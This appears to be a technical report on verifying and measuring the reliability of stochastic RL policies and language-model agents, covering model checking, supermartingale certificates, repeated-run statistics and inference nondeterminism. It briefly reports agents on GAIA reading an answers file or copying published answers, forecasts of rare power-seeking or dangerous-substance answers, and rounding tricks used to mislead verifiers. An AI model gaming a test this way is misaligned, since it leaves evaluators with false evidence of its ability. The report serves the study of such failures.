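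Suppose that within one region the score for "brake" lies between 1 and 2, and the score for "accelerate" between 0 and 0.5. The probability of accelerating is highest when its own score is 0.5 and the score for braking is 1, which gives 0.38. It is lowest with scores of 0 and 2, which give 0.12. A solver finds the range of each score exactly, but it can't handle the softmax, so Bacci and Parker apply the softmax to the ranges afterwards. (Their printed formula uses 1 minus the lowest score of the other actions where this example uses the lowest score itself. It would not always give a valid upper bound, so it is probably a misprint.)

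The result is an interval MDP, in which each transition has a range of probabilities instead of a single one. The model checker computes the probability of failure by always choosing the values in these ranges, and the part of each region, that make failure most likely. This gives an upper bound on the true probability of failure from any starting state in the region. The true probability may be much lower, and the method gives no lower bound.

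Wide ranges make the bound useless, so the method narrows them. It samples 1,000 states in a region, looks for the cut that best separates states where an action is likely from those where it is unlikely, and splits the region there. It stops when the gap between the highest and lowest probabilities falls below a threshold. In the example the gap is 0.26, so a threshold of 0.33 would leave the region whole and a threshold of 0.1 would split it.

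Bacci and Parker tested PPO policies on three tasks: keeping a ball bouncing with a paddle, driving without hitting the car ahead, and balancing a pole.

| Task | Steps covered | Upper bound on failure | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bouncing ball, narrow range of starts | 20 | 0 | 1 to 2 |
| Bouncing ball, wide range of starts | 20 | 0 to 0.63 | 30 to 111 |
| Cruise control | 7 | 0.031 to 0.62 | 29 to 176 |
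| Inverted pendulum | 6 | 0.057 | 69 to 71 |

The results within a row vary with the verifier's settings. For cruise control, the verifier gave a bound of 0.62 in 29 minutes when it used rectangular regions and a loose threshold, and saved time by reusing larger regions it had already visited. With octagons, a tighter threshold and no reuse, it gave 0.031 in 152 minutes. All of these upper bounds are valid, so the lowest is the one to use, and a high bound alone is not evidence that a policy is dangerous.

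The networks were small, with two hidden layers of 32 neurons for the ball and 64 for the other tasks. The horizons were typically the longest the researchers could check within three hours.

The zero risk for the bouncing ball is weak evidence that the policy learned to avoid failure, because any other policy would also have had zero risk from those starts. A softmax policy gives both actions some probability in every state, so its risk can be exactly zero only if no sequence of 20 actions from those starts ends in failure.

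The cruise-control result shows the danger of a short horizon. The starting states include gaps as small as 3 metres and speeds up to 4 metres per second faster than the car ahead, and the agent can brake at only 1 metre per second squared. If both extremes occur together, the gap after t seconds of full braking is

3 − 4t + t²/2

which reaches zero after about 0.84 seconds. No policy can prevent that collision. A bound of 0.031 over seven steps is possible only because the seven steps end before it happens.

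### Certificates that fall on average

The barrier functions used for deterministic policies have a counterpart for random systems. Take a function V of the state that is never negative, and suppose that its average value after the next step is never higher than its value now:

E[V(s′)] ≤ V(s)

The values of V along a run then form what probability theory calls a supermartingale. If V is at least λ in every unsafe state, Ville's inequality bounds the probability of ever reaching one:

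P(V ever reaches λ) ≤ V(s₀)/λ

The bound follows from stopping the run as soon as V reaches λ. If V reaches λ with probability q, the average of V is at least qλ, because V is never negative. The average cannot exceed the starting value V(s₀), so q is at most V(s₀)/λ.

Suppose a cleaning robot moves along a row of cells, with its charger at cell 0 and a staircase at cell 10. Its policy moves one cell towards the charger with probability 0.6 and one cell towards the stairs with probability 0.4, and the run ends at either end. The function V(x) = 1.5ˣ satisfies the condition, since

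0.4 × 1.5ˣ⁺¹ + 0.6 × 1.5ˣ⁻¹ = 1.5ˣ

For a robot that starts at cell 2, the probability of reaching the stairs is at most 1.5²/1.5¹⁰, or 3.9%. The function 1.5ˣ − 1 also works and gives the exact probability, 2.2%. The bound applies with no time limit because the run ends at the charger. If the robot set out from cell 2 again after every charge, each trip would carry the same risk, and the robot would eventually fall.

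Where the risk never goes away, the engineer can use a time limit and a weaker condition. If V rises by at most c per step on average, then

P(V reaches λ within K steps) ≤ (V(s₀) + cK)/λ

This follows from Ville's inequality after adding c to V for each remaining step. *Robust Safety under Stochastic Uncertainty with Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions* (2023) similarly bounds the probability of leaving a safe set within K steps by rescaling and shifting a barrier function over time.

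In the earlier cart example, the policy halves the distance x from the centre line at each step, and there are walls 2 metres to either side. Suppose the policy's Gaussian draw also shifts the cart by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.2 metres. With V = x², the average next value is 0.25x² + 0.04, so c is 0.04 and λ is 4. For a cart starting at the centre, the bound on the probability of hitting a wall within 20 steps is 0.8/4, or 20%. With V = x⁴, the bound falls to 0.7%, so its quality depends heavily on the choice of function. The true probability is far below one in a billion. Over unlimited time, the cart is certain to hit a wall, because a Gaussian draw can be arbitrarily large.

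### Whose randomness the proof covers

Many proofs about stochastic systems concern deterministic policies in a random environment. In *Stability Verification in Stochastic Control Systems via Neural Network Supermartingales*, Lechner, Žikelić and colleagues (2021) take a neural-network policy of this kind and look for a function V that falls by at least ε per step, on average, until the system reaches a target region. Since V can't go below zero, the average time to get there from a starting state s₀ is at most V(s₀)/ε.

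As in the deterministic case, a second network serves as V, a verifier checks it, and any counterexamples go back into training. The verifier has to bound the network's average output over all disturbances, because sampling would give only an estimate. The method succeeded on two control tasks. *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees* (Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues, 2022) extends the approach to prove a minimum probability of reaching the target safely, with no time limit, and tests it on three tasks.

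The randomness can also come from the hardware. In *Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Bacci and Parker (2020) verified deterministic policies whose commands sometimes fail, for example when a motor ignores a command or carries it out twice. Their 2022 method instead assumes a random policy and a deterministic environment. Gross and Spieker's chain includes randomness from both the policy and the environment.

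Treating the random draw of an action as one more disturbance doesn't always extend a proof for a deterministic policy to a version that samples its actions. Lechner and colleagues require that no disturbance can take the system out of the target region once it is inside. A Gaussian draw that moves a cart directly can take it out of any bounded region, so an engineer would have to truncate the draw first.

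Abate, Contro and colleagues (2026), in *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates*, do include the policy's own draws in the average. They also show that reinforcement learning already computes something close to a certificate. In a simple case, the agent gets a reward of 1 for every step in a target region that it never leaves. The value V^π(s), the expected discounted return from s, is then at most 1/(1 − γ), and it rises on average as the agent approaches the target. The function

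W(s) = 1/(1 − γ) − V^π(s)

therefore falls on average, as a certificate should. The proof requires that the policy reaches the target with probability 1 and within a bounded average time, so this kind of certificate can't establish that a policy succeeds 99% of the time. In the experiments, the researchers calculated the values exactly for a small grid world and confirmed the results with PRISM, another probabilistic model checker. A value network trained from experience would contain errors, so an engineer would have to check the inequality in every state before relying on it.

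### Language models

Newer tools apply model checking to language models. Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025), in *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models*, describe each state to a model in words, read an action from its answer, and build the chain from these actions. One task was Frozen Lake, a four-by-four grid of ice with holes, where the agent slips sideways two times in three. Four of the five models fell into a hole with a probability of at least 0.96, compared with 0.18 for a policy trained by deep Q-learning. The fifth, Mistral, had a probability of 0, but it reached only four states. Even the shortest route to the goal passes through seven cells, so Mistral could never have reached the goal and would have failed a reach-avoid specification.

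The researchers fixed the random seed so that each prompt always got the same answer. Each result therefore applies to the deterministic policy that one seed produces, and another seed could give different answers. To check the stochastic policy, they would have needed token probabilities, which the software running the models did not provide. The method was also slow for a model that writes out its reasoning. A small version of DeepSeek-R1 took more than four hours on Frozen Lake, which has 17 states.

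*Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025) uses token probabilities directly. Its tool, LLMChecker, starts from a prompt and treats each possible continuation as a state. At each step it follows the most likely tokens until their combined probability reaches a threshold α or their number reaches a limit k. The remaining probability goes to a single end state whose text the tool never examines. For Google's Gemma model, three tokens were enough on average to reach a combined probability of 0.9.

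This makes the calculation feasible but leaves a gap that grows with the length of the text. If the tool follows tokens that make up exactly 90% of the probability at each step, the ten-token continuations it covers have a total probability of only 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. If none of them contains a harmful phrase, the true probability of that phrase could still be as high as 65%. Following just three tokens at every step produces 59,049 ten-token texts, so the computation needed to close the gap grows quickly. Rare harmful outputs are also especially likely to begin with a token that the tool leaves out.

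For agents that use tools over many steps, even a model of the environment is usually missing. Only one study covered by *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, ProbGuard, addresses probabilistic safety, using Markov chains with error bounds that hold at a stated confidence level. The survey proposes learning such chains from records of an agent's runs and checking PCTL properties on them. Marzari and colleagues list rare failures over long horizons as an open problem. Learned chains are weakest on these failures because a path that never occurs in the records has zero probability in the chain, unless the method adds a margin for unseen events.

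## Measuring behaviour by repeated runs

Nobody can yet prove much about a language-model agent that works through a long task with real tools. The alternative is to run the agent many times and count the failures. This count is only an estimate, and even a large number of runs can provide little information if they don't cover the relevant situations.

### Which runs carry information

A deterministic policy that starts from the same state in a deterministic simulator does the same thing on every run, so the team has to vary something between runs, such as the starting position, the weather or the wording of a request.

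Repeated runs are informative even for a deterministic policy if the environment is noisy. In *Beyond Expected Return*, Flageat, Lim and Cully ran each trained policy 256 times on Ant, a simulated four-legged robot. They used policies from TD3, which trains deterministic policies, and from SAC with its action sampling switched off. They measured spread as the median distance of a return from the median return. In the standard task, with random starting positions, the spread was 0.7 for TD3 and 1.7 for SAC. When they trained and tested with noise on the motor commands, the spread was 108 for TD3, with an average return of about 5,000, and 119 for SAC, with an average return of about 6,750.

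That measure can miss the failures a safety team cares about. The paper's example is a robot that cooks an excellent breakfast 85% of the time and burns the eggs the other 15%. If all the excellent breakfasts score the same, the median distance from the median is zero, so the robot looks perfectly steady. A safety team should report how often the worst outcomes occur as well as the spread.

Testing a stochastic policy requires several runs from each starting state, as well as a variety of starting states, because one run without failures may have been luck.

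### Splitting the variance

Let Y be the result of a run and s its start. The total variance of Y splits into variation between starts and variation within a start:

Var(Y) = Var(E[Y|s]) + E[Var(Y|s)]

If Y is 1 for a failure and 0 for a success, a start with failure probability p has a within-start variance of p(1 − p). The three policies below all fail in 10% of runs, so each has a total variance of 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09.

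| Where the policy fails | Between starts | Within a start | Chance that a failure repeats from the same start |
|---|---|---|---|
| always, at one start in ten | 0.09 | 0 | 100% |
| half the time, at two starts in ten | 0.04 | 0.05 | 50% |
| one time in ten, at every start | 0 | 0.09 | 10% |

A test with one run per start can't distinguish these policies, but they need different remedies. An engineer can find the starts where the top-row policy fails and block them or retrain the policy on them. The bottom-row policy has no bad starts, and a user who sees it succeed learns nothing about whether it will succeed again.

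For a fixed number of runs, repeating starts makes the estimated failure rate less precise. With m starts and r runs from each, the variance of the estimate is the between-start variance divided by m, plus the within-start variance divided by mr. For the policy in the middle row, 1,000 runs from 1,000 starts give a standard error of 0.9 percentage points, while ten runs from each of 100 starts give 2.1. A team that wants only the overall rate should therefore use a new start for every run. To separate the between-start and within-start variance, it needs at least two runs from each of many starts.

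The share of the variance that lies between starts is called the intraclass correlation (ICC). For the three policies it is 1, 0.44 and 0. In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) measured the ICC for language-model agents, treating each task as a start. On GAIA, a set of assistant tasks that require browsing the web and working with files, it ranged from 0.304 to 0.774 depending on the model.

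Averaging several runs per task reduces the luck in each task's score. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) gives the reliability of an average over n runs as

ρₙ = n·ICC / (1 + (n − 1)·ICC)

The reliability of an agent's average scores on each task is the share of the variance in those averages that reflects real differences between tasks. To reach a reliability of 0.8, an agent with an intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) of 0.774 needs two runs per task, and one with an ICC of 0.304 needs ten. An ICC also depends on the choice of tasks. Adding some trivial tasks and some impossible ones raises it without making the agent more consistent on the rest.

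*A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) reran a Claude Sonnet agent five times on 87 tasks and found a variance of 0.143 between tasks and 0.040 within them, an intraclass correlation of 0.78. But of the 24 tasks the agent passed at least once, it passed only 12 every time. Across the agents in the study, tasks recorded as passes tended to score lower when rerun, and those recorded as failures tended to score higher. A team that reruns only the failures will therefore overrate its agent.

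### The rule of three

Suppose every run fails with the same probability p, independently of the others. The chance of n clean runs in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives

p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

If the true failure rate were higher than 3/n, there would be less than a 5% chance of seeing no failures in n runs. So after n runs without a failure, 3/n is the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate, a result known as the rule of three. A bound of 1% takes 300 runs without a failure, and a bound of 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000. At ten minutes a run, 30,000 runs take about 208 days of machine time.

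The approximation is poor for very small n. The exact bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). *V³AST-Bench* (2026), a safety test for coding agents, runs each attack four times and warns that zero successful attacks in four do not establish deterministic safety. After four such runs, the exact upper bound on the attack's success rate is 53%.

One failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n, and two raise it to 6.3/n. A team that wants to show a rate below 1 in 10,000 and allow for one failure therefore needs about 47,000 runs. The team should fix the number of runs in advance, because adding runs until the bound falls below the target makes a wrong conclusion more likely.

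An agent also has to be much safer than the target to have a good chance of passing. If its true failure rate is 1 in 20,000, it has a 22% chance of getting through 30,000 runs without a failure. At 1 in 100,000, the chance is 74%. Even a rate of 1 in 10,000 means an average of 100 failures a day if the agent runs a million times a day.

### What breaks the bound

The formula assumes independent runs. If the policy and the simulator are both deterministic, 30,000 runs from 300 starts include only 300 different runs, and the bound is 1% instead of 0.01%. Runs of a language-model agent can also be dependent, though less obviously, because they may share a simulated user, a set of documents or a server fault.

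The test conditions must also match those in use. Suppose a delivery robot passes 30,000 runs in dry weather, but 1% of its real trips are in rain. If it fails every time it rains, its failure rate in use is at least 1 in 100. The count of test runs must also restart after a repair or a change of prompt, tool or model version. If a team fixes each failure and reruns the same tests until they pass, the result shows that the agent can handle those tests, but not that it would handle new ones.

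The average failure rate is almost irrelevant when an adversary chooses the inputs. If one input in a million always causes a failure, a random test of 30,000 inputs has a 3% chance of including it, but an attacker who finds it can use it every time. The attacks on KataGo exploited rare failures in this way.

The bound also depends on how reliably the check detects failed runs. If the check misses half of all failures, the bound doubles to 6/n. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) tested agents on business tasks such as refunds and insurance claims by examining the records each agent left. Many failed attempts had ended normally after valid changes to the records, so a check of the agent's replies alone could have passed them.

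### Estimating rare failures from fewer runs

Importance sampling makes dangerous conditions more common in the test and corrects for this afterwards. Suppose gusts occur in one flight out of 1,000, and a drone fails in one in ten of those flights but never in the others. Its overall failure rate is 1 in 10,000. The team simulates a gust in half of its test flights and gives each failure a weight equal to the gust's real probability divided by its test probability, 0.001/0.5 = 0.002. In 1,000 simulated flights it should see about 50 failures, which gives an estimate of 50 × 0.002/1,000, or 1 in 10,000. If gusts were as rare in the test as in real flights, the team would probably see no failures in 1,000 flights.

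The same correction works for a stochastic policy's random choice of actions, because the team knows the probability of every action. But over a long run the weight is a product with one factor per step, so a few runs with enormous weights can dominate the estimate. The team also needs to know roughly which conditions are dangerous. If the drone also fails in fog and the team simulates only gusts, the estimate may be far too low.

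Splitting breaks a rare failure into stages that are each fairly common. Suppose a robot reaches a staircase only by passing three stages, each with a probability of 5% given the one before. The overall probability is 1 in 8,000. The team saves the state of every run that passes the first stage, restarts many copies from those states, and repeats this at the next stage. With 1,000 runs per stage, about 50 should pass each one, whereas it would take about 400,000 ordinary runs to see the robot reach the staircase 50 times. Splitting doesn't help if the policy and the simulator are both deterministic, because copies restarted from the same state would all behave identically.

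For language models, much of the danger lies in unusual queries that a small test is unlikely to contain. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, forecast the risk of such queries from the probabilities behind the model's answers:

1. For each test query, estimate the elicitation probability p, which is the chance that a sampled answer shows the unwanted behaviour.
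2. Take the ten queries with the largest p and convert each p to a score, −log(−log p).
3. Plot the logarithm of the share of queries that reach each score against the score, and fit a straight line. Under fairly general conditions, the theory of extreme values predicts a line of this kind.
4. Extend the line to a share of 1/n, where n is the number of queries expected in use.

Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that one query in n reaches. A straight line means that −log Q(n) shrinks by the same factor each time n grows tenfold. Suppose one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 1 in a million, and one in 1,000 has at least 1 in 10,000. In base 10, −log Q falls from 6 to 4, a factor of 2/3. The forecast value of −log Q is 2.67 for 10,000 queries, which is a probability of about 1 in 470, and 1.78 for 100,000 queries, which is about 1 in 60. A test that sampled one answer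 to each of 1,000 queries would almost certainly not have elicited the behaviour.

Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. Using samples of 100 to 1,000 queries, they forecast the highest probability that any one query among 10,000 to 90,000 would elicit the behaviour. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, so some forecasts were far off. They found that the total risk can be high even when no single query is especially dangerous. For example, half a million queries with a 1 in 100,000 chance each have a 99% chance of producing the behaviour at least once.

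The same probabilities can help predict failures in a deterministic version of the model. In a further experiment, the model chose between two answers, one of which was misaligned, for example because it sought power. A model that always picks the likelier answer gives the misaligned one only when its probability passes 0.5, so smaller probabilities don't show in its answers. The researchers took sets of system prompts (standing instructions from a developer) for which the probability never passed 0.5, and forecast how often it would do so over many more prompts. Their average error was about one order of magnitude.

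The forecasts assume that deployment queries come from the same distribution as the test queries, so they don't cover an adversary who adapts. They also use only ten data points, and the longest extrapolation the researchers checked was three orders of magnitude.

### Twelve measures of an agent's reliability

A failure rate doesn't show whether an agent fails on the same tasks every time, or whether anyone could have predicted the failures. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) propose twelve metrics in four groups, with each metric scored from 0 to 1.

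| Group | Metric | What it compares or counts |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | outcome | success or failure over repeats of a task |
| | action mix | how often each type of action occurs in each repeat |
| | action order | the sequence of actions in each repeat |
| | resources | cost, time and other resources used in each repeat |
| Robustness | faults | accuracy with and without tool failures |
| | environment | accuracy before and after changes such as new field names |
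| | prompt | accuracy before and after rewording the instructions |
| Predictability | calibration | stated confidence and actual success rate |
| | discrimination | confidence on successes and on failures |
| | Brier score | squared gap between confidence and outcome |
| Safety | compliance | share of tasks without a broken rule |
| | harm severity | how serious the violations are |

Outcome consistency for a task is (2p̂ − 1)², where p̂ is the share of runs that succeed. With five runs, an agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, one that succeeds four times scores 0.36, and one that succeeds three times scores 0.04. Five runs are few for this purpose. An agent that succeeds with probability 0.5 has a true value of 0, but over five runs its expected score is 0.2. (An earlier version of the metric gave 0 to every task without a unanimous result, which the team has since corrected.)

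Predictability here means how well an agent's confidence tracks its success, which is narrower than its meaning elsewhere in this report. The researchers ask the agent how confident it is after each task. Calibration alone can mislead, because an agent that succeeds on 70% of tasks and always reports 70% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help a user decide which answers to check. Discrimination measures how well confidence separates successes from failures, as the chance that a randomly chosen success has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure.

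Rabanser and colleagues calculate an overall reliability score by averaging consistency, robustness and the Brier score. They leave safety out because an average would hide the harm from an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm in the other 1%.

The study tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They ranged from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. The tasks were 165 from GAIA and 26 from τ-bench, which simulates customer service for an airline. Each model attempted each task five times, at temperature zero where the provider allowed it, though runs can differ even at that setting.

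Reliability improved only slightly over those two years, while accuracy rose steadily. The reliability gain was moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA. Calibration improved and agents broke fewer rules, but outcome consistency stayed low, and many models still did worse when the researchers reworded the instructions. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones.

Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the team's public results page, gives accuracies from 16.7% to 80% and reliability scores from 0.69 to 0.87. Comparing these ranges somewhat understates progress on reliability, because robustness, which makes up a third of the overall score, was already between 0.84 and 0.99 for every agent and had little room to rise. The six most reliable agents were also the six most accurate, but an agent can score high on outcome consistency by failing consistently. The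 agent with 16.7% accuracy scored 0.80 on that measure, and one with 50.3% accuracy scored 0.55.

Repeated runs can't reveal that a test is measuring the wrong thing. When the team audited its GAIA set-up, it found that agents could read a file containing the answers, and that some had gone straight to websites that published them. An agent that looks up the answer every time can produce very consistent results without solving the task. The team blocked both sources before publishing its final results.

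### Results for current models

Newer studies often report the chance that an agent succeeds on all of k attempts, averaged over tasks, alongside the chance that it succeeds at least once. In *FinancialAuditBench* (2026), a test of financial auditing, each model made eight attempts. The last column shows the approximate share of the variance that lies between tasks, calculated here from the success rates on one attempt and on two in a row.

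| Model | One attempt | All eight | At least one of eight | Share between tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 69% | 44% | 87% | 60% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 66% | 31% | 82% | 55% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44% | 18% | 64% | 55% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 44% | 13% | 76% | 40% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 28% | 18% | 44% | 70% |

GPT-6 Astra and the older GPT-5.6 Sol do equally well on a single attempt, but the newer model repeats its successes less often. Gemini 3.8 Flash has a much lower success rate than either, yet it matches GPT-5.6 Sol in the share of tasks solved on all eight attempts, because its successes are concentrated in tasks it nearly always solves.

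Li and colleagues found a similar drop over 20 attempts at business tasks. Claude Opus 5 succeeded on 66.5% of single attempts and completed 47.5% of the 507 tasks every time. If every task had been equally hard for it, it would have completed only about 0.03% of them every time, so most of its success came from tasks it could do dependably. Qwen3.8-27B, a much smaller model, solved 89% of tasks at least once but only 11% every time.

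How consistent a model is depends on the kind of work. In *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), a programming test, GPT-6 Astra was more consistent than Claude Opus 5.5, earning full credit on all five runs for 15 tasks, compared with 9 for Opus 5.5. However, Opus 5.5 earned full credit at least once on 47 tasks, compared with 36 for Astra. Claude Fable 5.1's results varied most between runs of the same task, but its total score was the most stable because these differences cancelled out. A stable benchmark score is therefore no evidence that a model will get the same result each time it attempts a given task.

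There is also evidence that newer models behave more consistently. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) found that they solve the tasks within their reach more often across repeats on every benchmark tested except HealthBench, a medical one. In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) asked models to choose between a sure payment and an even chance of 20 tokens or nothing, repeating each choice 50 times. They then estimated the sure payment that each model treated as equal to the gamble. The standard deviation of this estimate was at most 0.034 tokens for GPT-5.6 Sol, Grok 4.6 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, even at temperature 1. For Claude Opus 5 it was 0.312, the highest of the four, though the paper's text calls that model the most stable. The researchers think newer models are steadier because they calculate the expected payment, so a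 stochastic policy can behave almost identically each time when the task has a clear method.

Rabanser and colleagues' finding of little progress therefore holds for the models and benchmarks they tested, but not for every task studied since. Studies also differ in what they count as the same behaviour. In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026), agents typically used the same tools in the same order but gave them different values. A metric that records only the type of action would count refunds of $20 and $200 as the same behaviour.

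### Variation between training runs

All of these tests measure a finished policy, and a retrained copy may be much worse. Tanaka and Mahmood (2026), in *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained each of several algorithms 100 times per task with identical settings. They measured the spread as the gap between the 5th and 95th percentiles of performance, as a percentage of the range of possible or observed scores. These are averages for the last part of training:

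| Algorithm | Tasks | Spread |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 21 simulated control tasks | 33% |
| SAC | same | 25% |
| TD-MPC2 | same | 17% |
| TD-MPC | same | 11% |
| DQN | 5 Atari games | 24% |
| Rainbow | same | 21% |

TD-MPC and its successor learn a model of the environment and plan with it. Rainbow is an improved version of deep Q-learning (DQN). When the researchers ran ordinary supervised learning, such as image classification, for comparison, the spread was never above 5%. The control figures exclude 27 tasks on which at least one algorithm did badly even in its better runs, because the spread is small when every run fails.

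Common summary statistics can hide bad runs. On a task where the agent has to swing up a pendulum, 30% of PPO runs failed, but their results fell outside the range of one standard deviation around the mean. The standard error is worse, because it shrinks towards zero as the number of runs grows, however much the runs differ. Percentiles avoid both problems but need many runs. With five training runs, the chance of seeing at least one from the worst 5% is 23%. It takes 59 runs to raise that chance to 95%.

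Good results during training don't guarantee a good policy. In *Functional Graphs for Predicting and Explaining Goal Failure in Sparse Goal-Conditioned RL* (2026), agents with the same settings and similar training records reached between about 26% and 67% of their goals when tested. Results vary more between runs on some tasks than on others. *RLDISCOVER* (2026) reports that one algorithm solved a simulated pick-and-place task with only one of three training seeds, while PPO's returns on a hopping robot stayed between 3,444 and 3,575 across the same three seeds.

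On the pendulum task, a team that trained PPO once would have a 70% chance of getting a policy that works. If the team retrained with a new seed, perhaps after a minor software update, the new policy would have a 30% chance of not working, however thoroughly the team had tested the original. The rule of three applies to training runs too. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one run in ten produces a policy that doesn't work, the team would have to train about 30 policies and find that they all work.

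Few teams have the resources to do that for a large model. They can instead keep the exact weights they tested, or repeat all the tests for each retrained policy. Only a proof that rests on a safety filter still holds after retraining.

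## Making a run repeatable

Saving the exact weights preserves the policy but isn't enough to reproduce a particular run. An engineer tracing a fault or an investigator studying an accident has to replay what the agent did on one occasion, and a certification authority may want to see a reported test result reproduced. Random draws and the computer's arithmetic can both make a replay differ from the original run. The arithmetic is harder to control, and it affects deterministic policies too.

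### Replaying a random draw

Software calculates its random numbers from a starting value called the seed. A toy generator might multiply the last number by 5, add 3 and keep the remainder after dividing by 16. From a seed of 7 it gives 6, 1, 8, 11 and 10. Dividing these by 16 gives 0.375, 0.0625, 0.5, 0.6875 and 0.625. Suppose a policy goes left with probability 0.3, so the program sends the agent left whenever the number is below 0.3 and right otherwise. The agent goes right, left, right, right, right. Anyone who restarts the generator from 7 and gives the policy the same inputs gets the same five moves, although the policy is still stochastic.

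In general, the action is a fixed function of the input s and the random draw u, a = f(s, u), so an investigator who has both can recompute the action.

The seed reproduces the policy's draws only if the program uses the random numbers in the same order. If a later version takes one random number at start-up to name a log file, the policy's draws begin with 1 instead of 6, and the agent goes left, right, right, right. An engineer can avoid this by giving each component its own generator. Logging the draws is safer still, because the log remains usable even if the generator changes.

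A server that runs a language model for many users at once needs a different method. *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (LMSYS, 2025) describes the method used in SGLang, an open-source program for running such models. For each possible token, SGLang computes a number u between 0 and 1 from the request's own seed, adds −log(−log u) to the token's score, and picks the token with the highest total. Over many seeds, the choices follow the softmax probabilities. For example, if two tokens have scores of 4 and 6 and values of u of 0.9 and 0.3, their totals are 6.25 and 5.81, so SGLang picks the lower-scored token every time it gets that seed and input. According to the SGLang documentation page *Deterministic Inference*, a model at temperature 0.8 always gives the same response to a prompt for the same seed, and different responses for different seeds.

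Recorded random draws reproduce the actions only if the probabilities are also the same. If a replay computes the probability of going left as 0.3001 instead of 0.3, the action changes whenever the draw falls between the two, or about once in 10,000 steps. In a 1,000-token answer with an error of that size at every token, the chance that at least one token changes is 9.5%. After the first changed token, the model generates the rest of the answer from a different history.

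### Why temperature zero can give many answers

Probabilities can differ between runs because rounding makes a sum depend on the order of its terms. Szász and colleagues used this effect to mislead verifiers. For example, a machine that keeps three significant digits can get two different totals for 6, 1,000 and −1,000. If it adds from left to right, it rounds 1,006 to 1,010, then subtracts 1,000 and gets 10. If it cancels the two large numbers first, it gets 6. If this total is an action's score and a rival action scores 8, the order of addition determines which action a deterministic policy takes.

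Real hardware keeps more digits but has the same flaw. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), a post by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, gives an example in which eight numbers whose exact sum is zero are added in 10,000 random orders. The additions produced 102 different totals, all tiny.

Many engineers blame the graphics processor, whose cores finish in an unpredictable order and may add their results as they arrive. Thinking Machines Lab found that this isn't the cause when a language model generates text. The calculation of the next token normally involves no such additions, and in a test the same matrix multiplication gave identical results 1,000 times in a row. (Training is different, because a common method of computing gradients does add results as they arrive.)

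The order of additions changes with the batch size, which is the number of requests the server processes together. With few requests, the software may split one long sum across several cores to keep them all busy, while with many, each core can compute whole sums by itself. The server is deterministic in the sense that an identical set of requests gives identical results. But users can't control what other people send, so the answers each user gets vary with how busy the server is.

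To measure how much a model's answers vary at temperature zero, Thinking Machines Lab gave Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times and generated 1,000 tokens each time. The model produced 80 different answers, all identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, it wrote that Feynman was born in "Queens, New York" in 992 runs and "New York City" in the other eight. The most common full answer appeared only 78 times, so most of the differences arose later. The difference in birthplace wording is harmless, but in an agent's command the differing token could be part of a file name.

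*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* finds that the number and version of GPUs, like batch size, change a model's answers even when it always takes the most likely token. Reasoning models are especially sensitive because a rounding difference in an early token can lead to a different chain of reasoning and affect accuracy.

### Deterministic modes and what they cost

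The remedy is to add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. Thinking Machines Lab had to rewrite the three operations in a language model that add up long lists: normalisation, matrix multiplication and attention. For the first two, dividing the work the same way for every batch is enough, though this is somewhat slower. Attention is harder because it runs over the whole text so far, and a long text has to be split to keep the processor busy. Software usually chooses the number of pieces to suit the load, so 1,000 entries might become four pieces of 250. The new version fixes the size of the pieces instead, giving three of 256 and one of 232, so the boundaries stay the same when the load changes.

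With these changes, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical. In a speed test with a smaller model, the standard software took 26 seconds to process 1,000 requests. The first deterministic version took 55 seconds, and improving its attention step reduced that to 42 seconds.

LMSYS built on this work and reduced the average slowdown in SGLang to about 34%. Its engineers sent prompts 50 times in batches of varying make-up. In normal mode, one prompt produced as many as 18 different outputs, while in deterministic mode every prompt produced only one. They still recommended deterministic mode mainly for debugging and reproducibility.

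vLLM, another widely used serving program, now has such a mode as well. vLLM's *Batch Invariance* describes it as a beta feature that runs on certain NVIDIA, AMD and Intel processors and may reduce speed. The developers have verified it on a long list of models, including some from DeepSeek and OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS, and it works at temperature 0.7 with a seed. Without it, repeatability is not the default even for the same model, prompt and settings. A reply in *Two different runs give different answers*, a thread on vLLM's forum, advises fixing the seed and using the same hardware and software version.

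A team that tests in deterministic mode and then deploys without it to save money has tested only one of the 80 answers the deployed system can give. Deterministic mode is slower, and if it is too expensive to deploy, the team should run its safety tests in normal mode, under realistic load, and keep deterministic mode for tracking down faults.

### When the sampler and the trainer disagree

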